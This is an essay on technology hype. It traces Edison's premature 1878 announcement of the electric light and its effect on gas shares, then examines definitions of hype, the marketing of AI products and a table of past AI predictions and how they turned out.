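# Hype, the Genius Inventor and Industry's Influence on Debates about AI

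## Edison's announcement of the electric light, 1878

The public usually learns about a new technology from the people selling it, as is now happening with artificial intelligence (AI). Critics of the AI industry say that three stories that favour the companies shape public debate: that the public can take the industry's promises at face value, that its founders are exceptional people, and that nobody can stop the technology's progress. People told similar stories about earlier inventions, including the electric light, which the American inventor Thomas Edison announced in September 1878, more than a year before he had a practical lamp. His private telegrams survive alongside the newspaper reports, so a reader can compare his public claims with his actual progress.

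Edison was already famous when he announced the electric light in 1878. The year before, he had invented the phonograph, the first machine to record speech and play it back. Reporters who travelled to his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, to write about the machine soon began writing about Edison himself. On 10 April 1878 the New York Daily Graphic nicknamed him "The Wizard of Menlo Park". That spring a friend wrote from Chicago that schoolgirls were composing essays about him, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the Rutgers University project that publishes his archive. His biographer Randall Stross, in *Edison the Inventor, Edison the Showman*, credits him with accidentally discovering "the application of celebrity to business" and stresses that his fame came before the electric light.

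### The visit and the announcement

Electric light already existed in 1878, but only as the arc light, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993) gives its strength as 1,500 to 6,000 candlepower, against about 16 for an ordinary gas flame. That suited streets and factories but was far too bright for a parlour. Engineers had yet to "subdivide" the light, their term for spreading one machine's current over many small lamps. An incandescent lamp, in which current heats a thin conductor until it glows, would be small enough, but the conductor tended to melt.

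On 8 September 1878 Edison and a New York Sun reporter visited the Connecticut workshop of William Wallace, a brass manufacturer who had built a dynamo (an electrical generator) that fed up to ten arc lights. According to Time's *The great man regards his most famous invention*, Edison told Wallace, "I believe I can beat you making the electric light." Two days later, in the laboratory notebook entry *Electric Lighting*, his assistant Charles Batchelor recorded the first trials of an idea for doing so: a glowing platinum spiral heated a metal rod, which expanded and broke the circuit to keep the platinum from melting. On 13 September Edison telegraphed Wallace, "Hurry up the machine I have struck a big bonanza".

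The New York Sun published *Edison's Newest Marvel* on 16 September. "I have it now!" Edison told the reporter. He said that one machine could power a thousand lights, or ten thousand, and that fifteen or twenty of Wallace's dynamos with a 500-horsepower engine would light all of lower New York. Householders would keep their gas fixtures, put electric lights in them and send their meters back to the gas companies. The same wire would supply power for sewing machines and heat for cooking. He said the public would see the light within "a few weeks".

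The article also priced electric light at about a twentieth of the cost of gas. Light equal to that from 1,000 cubic feet of gas, which cost New Yorkers $2.50 to $3, would cost 12 to 15 cents. The reporter did not say who had calculated this. A few lines earlier, Edison had given other figures, which made electricity forty-six times cheaper with steam power and 95 per cent cheaper with water power. Taken literally, these make water power more expensive than steam, which suggests that nobody had calculated them very carefully.

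Edison had only the regulator. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* concludes from his notes and early patent filings that he believed this device had solved the problem. His telegram to Wallace, in which he had no reason to exaggerate, supports that conclusion. He seems to have been sincere in September, but the regulator had not solved the problem.

### The fall in gas shares

British investors owned Britain's gasworks and a large share of those in foreign cities, and electric light had not worried them much. On 5 October The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that lighting the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris by electricity cost twelve times as much as by gas, and that people with money in gas saw no present danger. Arc lights threatened only gas street lighting, but Edison said he could light homes, which made up 90 per cent of the lighting market by IEEE-USA InSight's estimate.

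Investors began selling gas shares within days. On Tuesday 8 October The Times printed a letter in which Edison said he had solved the subdivision of the electric light, together with the Sun's description. That Saturday The Spectator reported that many gas shares had fallen by 5 to 10 per cent, and a longer article in the same issue put the losses at between £3 and £17 a share. Some selling had started before the letter appeared, since Edison's London associate George Gouraud reported a "Panic in gas shares" in a telegram to him on 7 October.

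*Fall in Gas Shares*, in New Zealand's Lyttelton Times, lists London prices for late August and 25 October. Imperial Continental stock fell from 173–178 to 130–140, or about 23 per cent at the midpoints. Commercial fell by about 22 per cent and the London company by about 18 per cent, while preference stock in the Gas Light and Coke company fell by only about 9 per cent. These figures cover two months of a bad autumn for British investors, so they overstate Edison's own effect.

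Hardly any of the sellers can have known what they were reacting to. *Electric Vs. Gas Light*, an American newspaper item, remarked that few people in England had any idea what the improvement was. *The Spectator* attributed belief in Edison's announcement to the phonograph, which the British public saw as almost a miracle. Its writer accepted that Edison had probably subdivided the light and thought gas lighting's dominance might be ending, but doubted the price.

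Edison was more careful in private. "I have only correct principle," he told Gouraud in a telegram of 8 October, adding that the details needed six months and that Gouraud should say nothing publicly. A few days later he showed a New York Herald reporter a single lamp, next to a gas jet for comparison. The Herald's report of 12 October, which a New Zealand paper reprinted as *Electric Lighting*, quoted him as saying, "The substance of it is all right now". He mentioned that "the usual details" remained, but not that they needed six months. The reporter gave the cost as less than a third of that of gas, whereas the price advertised less than four weeks earlier had been a twentieth.

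### Fifteen months of promises

Edison attracted money well before he produced the lamp. On 12 October his lawyer, Grosvenor Lowrey, told him in a letter that he expected to place $30,000 at his disposal for experiments. By 23 October Lowrey was writing that "The applications come pouring in", including one from a sewing-machine maker that wanted the light at once in a factory 1,100 feet long. The next day Gouraud sent another telegram from London, passing on advice to float a company there for £1 million.

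*How Thomas Edison Tricked the Press* (Tara Isabella Burton, Smithsonian magazine, 2023) describes how Edison kept journalists happy in the meantime. His bulb could burn for only a few minutes, so he gave each reporter a short private showing and ushered them out before it failed. He told one reporter that it would last "forever, almost".

In January 1879 Edison's backers at the bank Drexel, Morgan & Co. heard that he had been forced to give up platinum. Lowrey told Edison in a letter of the 25th that the partners had jokingly asked whether he knew anybody who wanted to buy their stock. Lowrey thought they would hold firm, and they did. In a postscript he regretted that the public had been "taken into confidence in this matter too early", which gave sceptics a chance to voice their doubts.

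Edison eventually chose carbon over platinum, which was expensive and had too low a resistance for the system he had in mind. Carbon burns up in air, but Constituting America's *November 4, 1879* explains that better vacuum pumps let his staff return to it. He had a workable carbon filament in October 1879. In a memorandum of 20 December, his machinist John Kruesi ordered a hundred lamp holders, ten street lights and a boardwalk towards the railway station for the public opening. On New Year's Eve, visitors saw 53 lamps burning in and around the laboratory, according to the newspaper count in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Demonstrating the New Light*.

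The Spectator reported on 3 January 1880 that gas shares had fallen again, by nearly ten per cent in the week, though the sellers were calmer this time. The Times's correspondent, who was staying in Edison's house, had made a bolder claim about price than before, putting the cost of the light at one-fortieth of that of gas. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* did not accept this estimate. It argued that the figure probably left out the wages of whoever minded the engine, and that Edison, who had spent a great deal of time designing a meter, would hardly need one if the light cost next to nothing.

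The commercial system opened on 4 September 1882, from a power station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan. "I have accomplished all that I promised," Edison told a trade journal. The Herald reported in *Edison's Illuminators* that about three thousand lamps were lit that evening. Carl Sulzberger, in *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*, gives about 400, for some 85 customers. The company counted only 2,323 installed lamps six weeks later, so the Herald's figure cannot be right.

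Most of what Edison described in 1878 came true. Small steady lamps hung from the old gas fixtures, wires ran under the streets, and customers had meters. But the light was not as cheap as he had predicted. The company charged nothing for current until early 1883, and when bills arrived, according to an admiring account that Sciensity (2013) reprints, they "compared fairly with gas bills". Even by that account, Edison had missed his own figure by a factor of about twenty. In December 1883 his aide Samuel Insull wrote to James Harris that the 16-candle lamp cost more than gas light. The month before, the Edison company in Brockton had sent out a circular by William Jenks to persuade customers that a bill higher than their old gas bill did not mean a faulty meter. Shiman reports a belief that the New York plant lost money until the late 1880s, and describes electric light in that decade as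 a better product for people willing to pay extra.

### Narrative, framing and performative claims

All three stories that critics find in talk about AI appeared here. Edison made his promise before the product existed. Investors accepted it largely because of who he was, since they had no lamp to inspect. People took it as settled that electric light would replace gas, and disagreed mainly about how long it would take. But gas shares recovered, the companies kept their high profits through the 1880s, and Shiman cites reports that gas sales rose after electric light arrived, because people used to bright streets wanted brighter rooms.

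A narrative joins events into a sequence with causes and an expected ending. "The Wizard has solved it, and gas is finished" is a narrative, and people who accepted it interpreted later news to fit. They saw a delay as a detail to clear up, and a lamp that glowed for three minutes as proof that Edison had succeeded.

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and so which judgments seem natural. Edison described his system as a better kind of gas supply, with burners, mains and meters, so the natural question was which light was cheaper. The Spectator tried another frame in October 1878, pointing out that darkness had always limited how long the poor could be made to work and that cheap light would remove this protection. This was consistent with Edison's description, but it raised the question of whether people should want electric light at all.

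A statement about the future is performative when it changes what people do now, and so can help bring that future about. Edison's announcement did this fairly directly by attracting backers, who paid for the experiments that produced the lamp. Edison told Gouraud that even gas men in New York had "hedged by going in with me". But belief in the announcement did not make platinum suitable or bring the cost of electric light down to a twentieth of that of gas. Other inventors, including Joseph Swan in England, were also close to a working lamp, so the announcement probably had more effect on who built the system than on whether it was built.

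### Three questions to ask of a claim

Arguments about announcements like this one tend to mix up three questions: whether the claim is true, who gains if people believe it, and what believing it changes. They need separate answers, because the answer to one settles very little about the others. Edison stood to gain from the Sun's reports, and Gouraud told him that the coverage was advertising no money could buy. That was a good reason to check what Edison said, but it could not show that he was wrong, and he turned out to be right about subdivision. The announcement also had effects while the claim was still false, as shares fell and money moved in October 1878.

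Comparable claims about AI today come mostly from the people who run the companies developing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have all told the public to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within years or at most a decade or so. Investors, consultants and some politicians repeat the forecasts. Critics object that the forecasters want to sell shares and influence laws, and that outsiders often cannot examine the systems behind the claims. They also argue that debating when a powerful machine will arrive leaves little room to ask who should control it, or whether to build it. Some of these objections would apply even if the forecasts were accurate, because they concern how the forecasts affect the people who hear them.

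Edison's case also shows that "hype" cannot simply mean a false claim. His claim was false on 16 September 1878 but mostly true four years later. *Heroes of the Telegraph*, a popular book of inventors' lives, records that people blamed Edison severely for the panic, though events had by then borne him out "in all but the question of cost". They had some reason to blame him, because he had told them he was finished when he had only a principle and a few days of trials. A word for that fault has to refer to the evidence a speaker has at the time, however things turn out afterwards.

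## What hype is and what it does

Hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Edison's September 1878 announcement was hype by this definition, although most of it came true. Researchers who study hype usually use other definitions. Some define it as a false picture of what a product can do. Sociologists of technology tend to study how promises affect what people do, whether or not the promises are true. The two groups disagree even about ordinary cases.

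### Hype as misrepresentation

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, two critics of the AI industry, give the bluntest definition in Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They call AI hype "a lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't, or soon will do something it won't. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) also connects hype with descriptions that misrepresent or exaggerate what computer systems can do, but it doesn't require that anyone meant to deceive.

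Under this definition, a critic can check for hype by comparing the product with its advertisement, but the critic has to know the subject. *Measuring AI Hype — With AI*, from MIDAS, a data science institute at the University of Michigan, describes a researcher who asked a language model to rate how far the abstracts of scientific papers overstated their findings. The model gave almost every paper a two or three out of ten, because it didn't know the fields well enough to judge the claims. She then had models write versions of the same abstract, from very cautious to very promotional, so that she could place the real one among them, but that failed too.

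A larger problem is that many promotional claims concern the future, and nobody can check a statement about 2035 against the facts. The definition also misses anyone who misleads with true statements, for example by showing only the one good result out of twenty.

### Hype as a promise that changes behaviour

The sociology of expectations studies claims about future technology for their performative effect, meaning how they change what people do now. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente did much to start it with a 1993 study of promises in technical development. Nik Brown and Mike Michael argued in 2003 that many scientific ventures depend on promises for their momentum, and in 2006 Mads Borup, Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente brought the work together as a field.

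Van Lente later described how a widely shared promise helps a new technology, whether or not the promise is accurate. It gives backers a reason to protect a project that cannot yet cover its costs. It also helps engineers choose a direction when several look possible, and lets companies, funders and regulators plan around the same expected future.

Some writers defend exaggeration. New technologies often can't produce evidence until somebody has paid to build them, and some only work well once many people use them, so investors who waited for proof would never invest. The economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument in 1967, which he called the "hiding hand". He thought people underestimate how hard a project will be and so start it, then find solutions they hadn't expected once they are committed.

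This defence tends to rely on examples from projects that survived, but overconfidence must have ruined many others that nobody wrote up. Hype for one technology can also take attention and money away from another. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation, but programmable logic controllers, which switch machines on and off in sequence, arguably changed factories more.

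Under the performative definition, a careful forecast and a reckless one count the same if they raise the same amount of money. The definition is therefore useful for explaining how a technology got funded, but nearly useless for judging whether the people who asked for the money behaved well. That judgment can be made by asking what evidence a speaker had at the time, and the effects of the claim can be considered separately.

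### How a promise becomes an obligation

Van Lente's best-known idea is the promise-requirement cycle, in which a vague promise becomes specific duties. The history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows each step.

The cycle begins with a promise broad enough to appeal to many people. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI to benefit all of humanity. Its 2018 charter named the goal as AGI and described it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave no way to measure this.

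Investment follows hype. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) points out in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI went on to raise what was then the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up, while researchers still disagreed about what AGI meant and whether anyone could build it.

Backers then want to know what they are paying for, so they turn the promise into requirements. According to The Information, a technology news site, a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. This made the promise measurable, but it defined AGI rather differently from OpenAI's charter.

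The people who made the promise soon have to meet these requirements themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank said the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI finished reorganising in October.

Finally, both sides look at the results and strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term. The October agreement with Microsoft required a panel of independent experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The adjusted promise can attract new money, which starts the cycle again.

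People inside such a cycle can keep a promise going without lying. Once a company has hired staff and signed contracts because of an expectation, abandoning it is expensive, and investors tolerate a gap between promise and performance as long as some successes arrive. Turning a promise into requirements also changes who can enforce it. OpenAI made its original promise to humanity, but Microsoft and SoftBank could set terms. However, requirements also make a promise easier to test, because a company that has agreed to a figure or a deadline can visibly miss it.

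### The Gartner hype cycle

Since 1995 the consultancy Gartner has promoted a much better-known pattern, the hype cycle, which plots expectations of a technology over time. A breakthrough or product launch starts the publicity, and expectations rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint people, recover slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity" when mainstream buyers arrive. Every year Gartner places current technologies on the curve, and companies use the charts to decide when to invest. According to *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026), the 2024 chart showed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) coming off the peak and approaching the trough.

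The evidence that technologies generally behave like this is poor. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the curve in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not consistently fit the model. The investor Michael Mullany, quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, went through all seventeen emerging-technology charts that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the curve because they remember technologies that were oversold and later succeeded, and forget the rest.

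Both tests use technologies that Gartner chose to list, and rely on its analysts' judgments about where to place them. They can't measure how often inventions in general follow the curve, but they show that it is a poor fit for the cases its makers selected. The curve is also hard to refute with a single example, because a defender can always say that a technology that hasn't recovered is still in its trough.

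Part of the problem may be that expectations exist at several levels. People can lose faith in one product while their expectations of the whole field keep rising, and a single curve for "AI" cannot show both. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable voice assistant that went on sale in 2024, disappointed its buyers, and Humane switched it off in February 2025. A month later, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round.

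van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, took a more modest approach and compared three cases: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. Belsunces Gonçalves draws from their work the point that promises with vague or general uses survive disappointment better, because promoters can attach them to something else. A narrow promise, such as a treatment for one disease, leaves much less room for this. Artificial intelligence is about as general as a promise can get.

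### Techniques in the promotion of AI

Companies staged product launches long before ChatGPT. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a case study of the hype around ChatGPT, reviews earlier research on iPhone presentations and showcase videos for flying taxis. Promoters of AI also use techniques that depend on AI's distinctive nature.

Many AI terms have both a technical and an everyday sense. LaCroix and colleagues use the word "glosslighting" for giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition and benefiting when listeners hear the familiar meaning. If somebody objects, the speaker can fall back on the definition. Their main example is "reasoning". In 2022 Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. They left open whether the model was really reasoning, but their paper's title said that the method "elicits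 reasoning". Later reports on GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used the word with little qualification.

The public hears "alignment" as a promise that AI will share human values, while researchers often mean that a system scores well on some narrow measure, such as a model of what human raters prefer.

AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics, so "reasoning" in its everyday sense fits their results much better than it did in 2022, whether or not machines have thoughts. But the narrow measures of "alignment" still differ greatly from what the public takes the word to mean. LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity strategic even when a speaker is sincere, because they focus on its foreseeable effects and the rewards for using it. Such words are hard to avoid. Zhu and colleagues warn that "understanding" credits AI with too much, yet a page or so later they write that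 a device "understands context" by combining its knowledge, microphone and camera.

Making AI seem human is a closely related technique. Companies name their products assistants, companions and copilots, or give them a face. The usual term for an error, "hallucination", also suggests a mind that perceives things wrongly, when a language model has produced a likely but false sequence of words. A familiar role helps buyers see what a product is for, but it can also lead them to expect human judgment.

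Promoters can also leave the date of a promise open. Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term "deep hype" for overpromising about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check the promise now. Ordinary hype pushes investors to act before an opportunity closes, and it fades when the product arrives or fails to arrive. Deep hype can hold attention and investment for much longer. His main case is AGI, where he finds uncertainty about what it is, what people will use it for and when it will come, and also about its effects on the economy, government and human survival.

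The idea explains a good deal, but AGI fits it less neatly than he suggests. Its promoters often do give dates. In a recording that opens Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Elon Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. But there is no agreed test for "smarter", so a promoter can give a precise date and still argue afterwards about whether it happened. The $100 billion definition also shows that people with enough bargaining power can get even AGI defined in measurable terms.

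### Fifty-three promotional videos

Zhu and colleagues published the most detailed study of these techniques in June 2026. They chose 34 generative AI products for creative workers such as designers and film-makers, from large and small companies, then dropped five meant mainly for software developers. For the remaining 29, they collected 53 YouTube videos dated from August 2022 to July 2024, nearly all from the companies' own channels. They picked launches, trailers and general introductions with high view counts, and left out tutorials and advertisements by influencers.

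The first author divided the videos into 248 units and labelled the claims, images and persuasive methods in each. She built a list of 67 codes from 20 videos. After the team merged and regrouped the codes, she applied the revised list to the remaining videos. The team settled disagreements by discussion and identified six patterns of hype.

| Pattern | Videos out of 53 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
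| Mystify AI | 50 | Hides how the product works, inflates its results, leaves out risks, or presents it as magic |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Promises that everyone can now do skilled work, or that workers will escape dull tasks |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Announces a transformed future, or sells unfinished features as breakthroughs |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Gives the product a human role, trait or body |
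| AI washing | 11 | Borrows ChatGPT's reputation, compares unfairly with older products, or offers AI as the answer to everything |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggests that people without the product will fall behind |

One video promised to make users "10x more efficient". Another put the slogan "the best Windows ever" in bold above a faint, tiny notice that the screens were simulated. Only four videos included a statement that the AI output was unmodified, and eight included one about safety, compliance or limits on use, such as that a product was not for medical purposes.

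Most videos mixed hype with useful information. Zhu and colleagues also identified four patterns of responsible communication, each of which appeared in 11 to 18 videos. Some companies used a diagram to explain how a system worked, or showed its real interface. One company told a story in which a small humanoid robot helps staff meet a deadline and win promotion, but also described quite specifically who could use the product and for what. Hype appeared throughout the two years and changed little.

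The figure of 50 out of 53 includes videos that simply fail to mention risks, so it does not mean that 50 companies made false claims. The researchers say that missing disclosures are a large part of why the category is so common. The team did not test the products against the videos, so the study can identify an inflated style of promotion but can't measure how inflated it was. The claim that a product is easy for beginners, which counts under "Democratise AI", may well be true. One person did most of the coding, and all the material was in English and mostly about Western products. The study also stops in mid-2024, so it describes advertising for weaker systems than people use now.

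The researchers also did not ask viewers what they believed. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) comes closer to that question by looking at people who bought the Humane AI Pin or the Rabbit R1, a pocket-sized assistant from the same period. A TED talk that previewed the Pin drew about 2.3 million views on TED's site. One person who bought both devices remembered the videos and talks as "just like, whoa, really?" Another said, "I knew it was all marketing," and bought anyway. Disappointed owners tended to call the devices a scam, whereas owners of older voice assistants had complained that the machine misheard them. A handful of buyers can't show how common either reaction was, but the second buyer shows that people can discount hype and still act on it.

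### Sincere exaggeration and true feats

Sincere exaggeration is a difficult case if hype is defined as lying. Edison, for example, seems to have been sincere in September 1878, and so not lying. LaCroix and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving intent out of their definition, as does a definition based on evidence. Sincerity still matters when deciding how to respond to hype, because the threat of a fine may deter a liar, but a sincere enthusiast needs somebody outside the project to check the work.

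The evidence test has its own weakness, since the speaker may have evidence that nobody else can see. An AI company may base a forecast on tests of a model it hasn't released. Outsiders can fairly say that the public evidence doesn't support the forecast, but they can't be confident that it is hype. The company still can't reasonably expect them to take the forecast on trust.

True achievements raise a different problem, as mathematicians found when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the argument over credit that followed, and quote the mathematician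 Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem, as saying "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the companies' methods. According to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the declaration came out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent to consult more widely. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reported it as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians.

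The Fields medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems. In the passages quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, they objected that companies' use of such problems as a benchmark is "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good marker of progress because the person who solved it had usually found a new method. If a machine can produce the answer without people gaining the method, solving the problem no longer shows the same progress.

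Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argued that understanding has practical value because people who lack it can't work out which question they need to ask, so being able to get answers from mathematicians or machines isn't enough.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), predicting that the objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. A community may have to interpret AI's output in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that competes to solve such problems, and the medallists owe some of their standing to solving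 hard ones, so both sides have an interest in the answer. By mid-September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, though Tim Gowers, also a medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

If hype means misrepresentation, OpenAI's claim about the theorem was not hype, because the company had the solution it said it had. The performative definition covers the announcement's effect on expectations, but it would also cover the effect of any other impressive result. The medallists object to something closer to framing. By choosing famous problems, a company encourages the public to measure mathematics by the number of problems solved.

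Hype can come in when somebody uses the theorem as evidence of something larger. The AI industry has put extraordinary resources into theorem proving, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, because it regards proving theorems mechanically as key to a more general ability to reason. That may be right. But a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it, which is not true of most legal advice or management decisions. A claim that success in mathematics carries over to such work needs evidence from that work.

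### The objection that hype is the wrong target

Blix and Glimmer offered their definition to argue against relying on it. Their Liberal Currents essay argues that critics of AI spend too much effort exposing exaggerated claims, because most of the harm would remain even if every advertisement were accurate. They think critics should ask who the technology serves and what those people use it for.

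One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to search social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with government policy. It will certainly flag the wrong people. But Blix and Glimmer argue that if the aim is to increase deportations and frighten people out of speaking, errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Complaining that the software is less accurate than its seller claimed would miss the point, since a perfectly accurate version might be worse.

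Their other main example is wages. A company's announcement that AI will soon replace a kind of worker is both a sales pitch to investors and a threat to those workers. An employer can use the threat in pay negotiations even if the software is mediocre, much as cheap furniture took over a large part of its market despite being worse than what it replaced. Blix and Glimmer base this argument on supply and demand and offer no wage data.

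They concede that rebutting false claims is still important, and say that many of the critics they have in mind already care about politics and power. The visa example seems to me the stronger of the two, because no definition of hype has much bearing on a tool that does what its owner wants.

The wage example shows why expectations matter. A threat to replace workers lowers pay only if the workers or their employer believe it could be carried out. If a union can show that the software fails at a third of the job, its members can more easily refuse a pay cut. Where the software can do the work, rebutting claims about it won't help them, and Blix and Glimmer are right that the argument has to be about who gains.

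Researchers in the Hype Studies group, whom Hendrix interviewed in March 2026, would say that the objection is based on too narrow an idea of hype, because the study of hype already includes who benefits from it. Belsunces Gonçalves, a co-founder of the group, treats hype as a matter of power, because people differ greatly in how far they can spread a story about the future and how much they profit from it. Marché Arends, a South African journalist who spent a year investigating companies that recruit African workers to train language models, treats hype as a tool of control and asks who should be held responsible for the harm.

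This sense of hype answers the charge of ignoring politics, but it is much broader. It includes news coverage, investment and government policy, and Arends adds that activists also use hype to mobilise communities. Someone who wants to know whether a particular company claimed more than it could support still needs the narrower meaning.

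## How past predictions about AI turned out

Researchers and companies have been promising AI advances by specific dates since 1957, and most of those dates have passed. Here, a prediction counts as right only if what it described had happened by the date the speaker gave, so one that came true thirty years late is a miss. Quotations use the speaker's own words or those of the press report, because some well-known versions are inaccurate.

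| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI researchers, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| US Navy, 1958, on the first perceptron | "will be able to read and write" | About 1959 | Missed |
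| Simon, 1960, on machines | "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962, on machines taking over science | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | Missed |
| IBM, 2011, on the first medical products from Watson | "18-24 months" | February 2013 | Met, but the products later failed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed |
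| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | End of 2020 | Missed by more than four years |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025, on the next three to six months | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for programming as a whole |
| Amodei, March 2025, on what "may" be true in twelve months | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | "May" makes it impossible to score |

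### Chess, the perceptron and "any work that a man can do"

Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence, because they and a colleague had written a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions that Simon made in a 1957 speech. Two were that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in computer music within ten years, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The music forecast is hard to score because he didn't say which critics, or how many.

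IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Herbert Simon to ask for the source of his prediction about chess (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that he regarded his predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. He was right that a computer would beat the world champion, but it happened thirty years after 1967, the date he had predicted.

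The forecast was also wrong about what a computer chess champion would mean. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected many old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history according to which the first AI researchers believed that chess contained the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, could only play chess.

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used an ordinary IBM computer to show reporters the idea behind his perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. The Conversation's *We've been here before* quotes the most famous sentence from the New York Times report, in which the Navy, which was funding the work, expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious. The Navy gave no date for this, so nobody could ever show that it was wrong. In the same report, it made a less ambitious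 prediction with a date, expecting a perceptron that could read and write in about a year for $100,000.

Rosenblatt's group had the Mark I perceptron working by 1960. It had 400 light sensors and could sort images, but it did not write. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains the machine to tell men from women, and it misclassifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair.

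Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers for the inflated expectations. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said that he had meant the perceptron mainly as a model of the brain. The reporters did exaggerate, but his own claims gave them ample material. In his partial defence, he had warned in his laboratory's magazine that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future" (Rosenblatt, 1958). But in the same article he announced the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and discussed automatic translators and robot passengers in space.

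Modern neural networks descend from the perceptron, and machines can now talk, see and write, so most of the Navy's predictions came true about sixty years later.

Writers usually date Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also found that Simon expected people to keep a relative advantage in some kinds of work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Simon was predicting what machines could technically do, and he expected employers to keep hiring people where the machines' lead was smallest. The prediction was still wrong, but less foolish than the short quotation suggests.

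The table omits the most quoted early forecast because Marvin Minsky, its supposed author, denied making it. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The Life article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The Conversation and Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, both treat the quotation as genuine, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky had protested at the time and later called it "made up". Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", which was also optimistic, though not an exact deadline.

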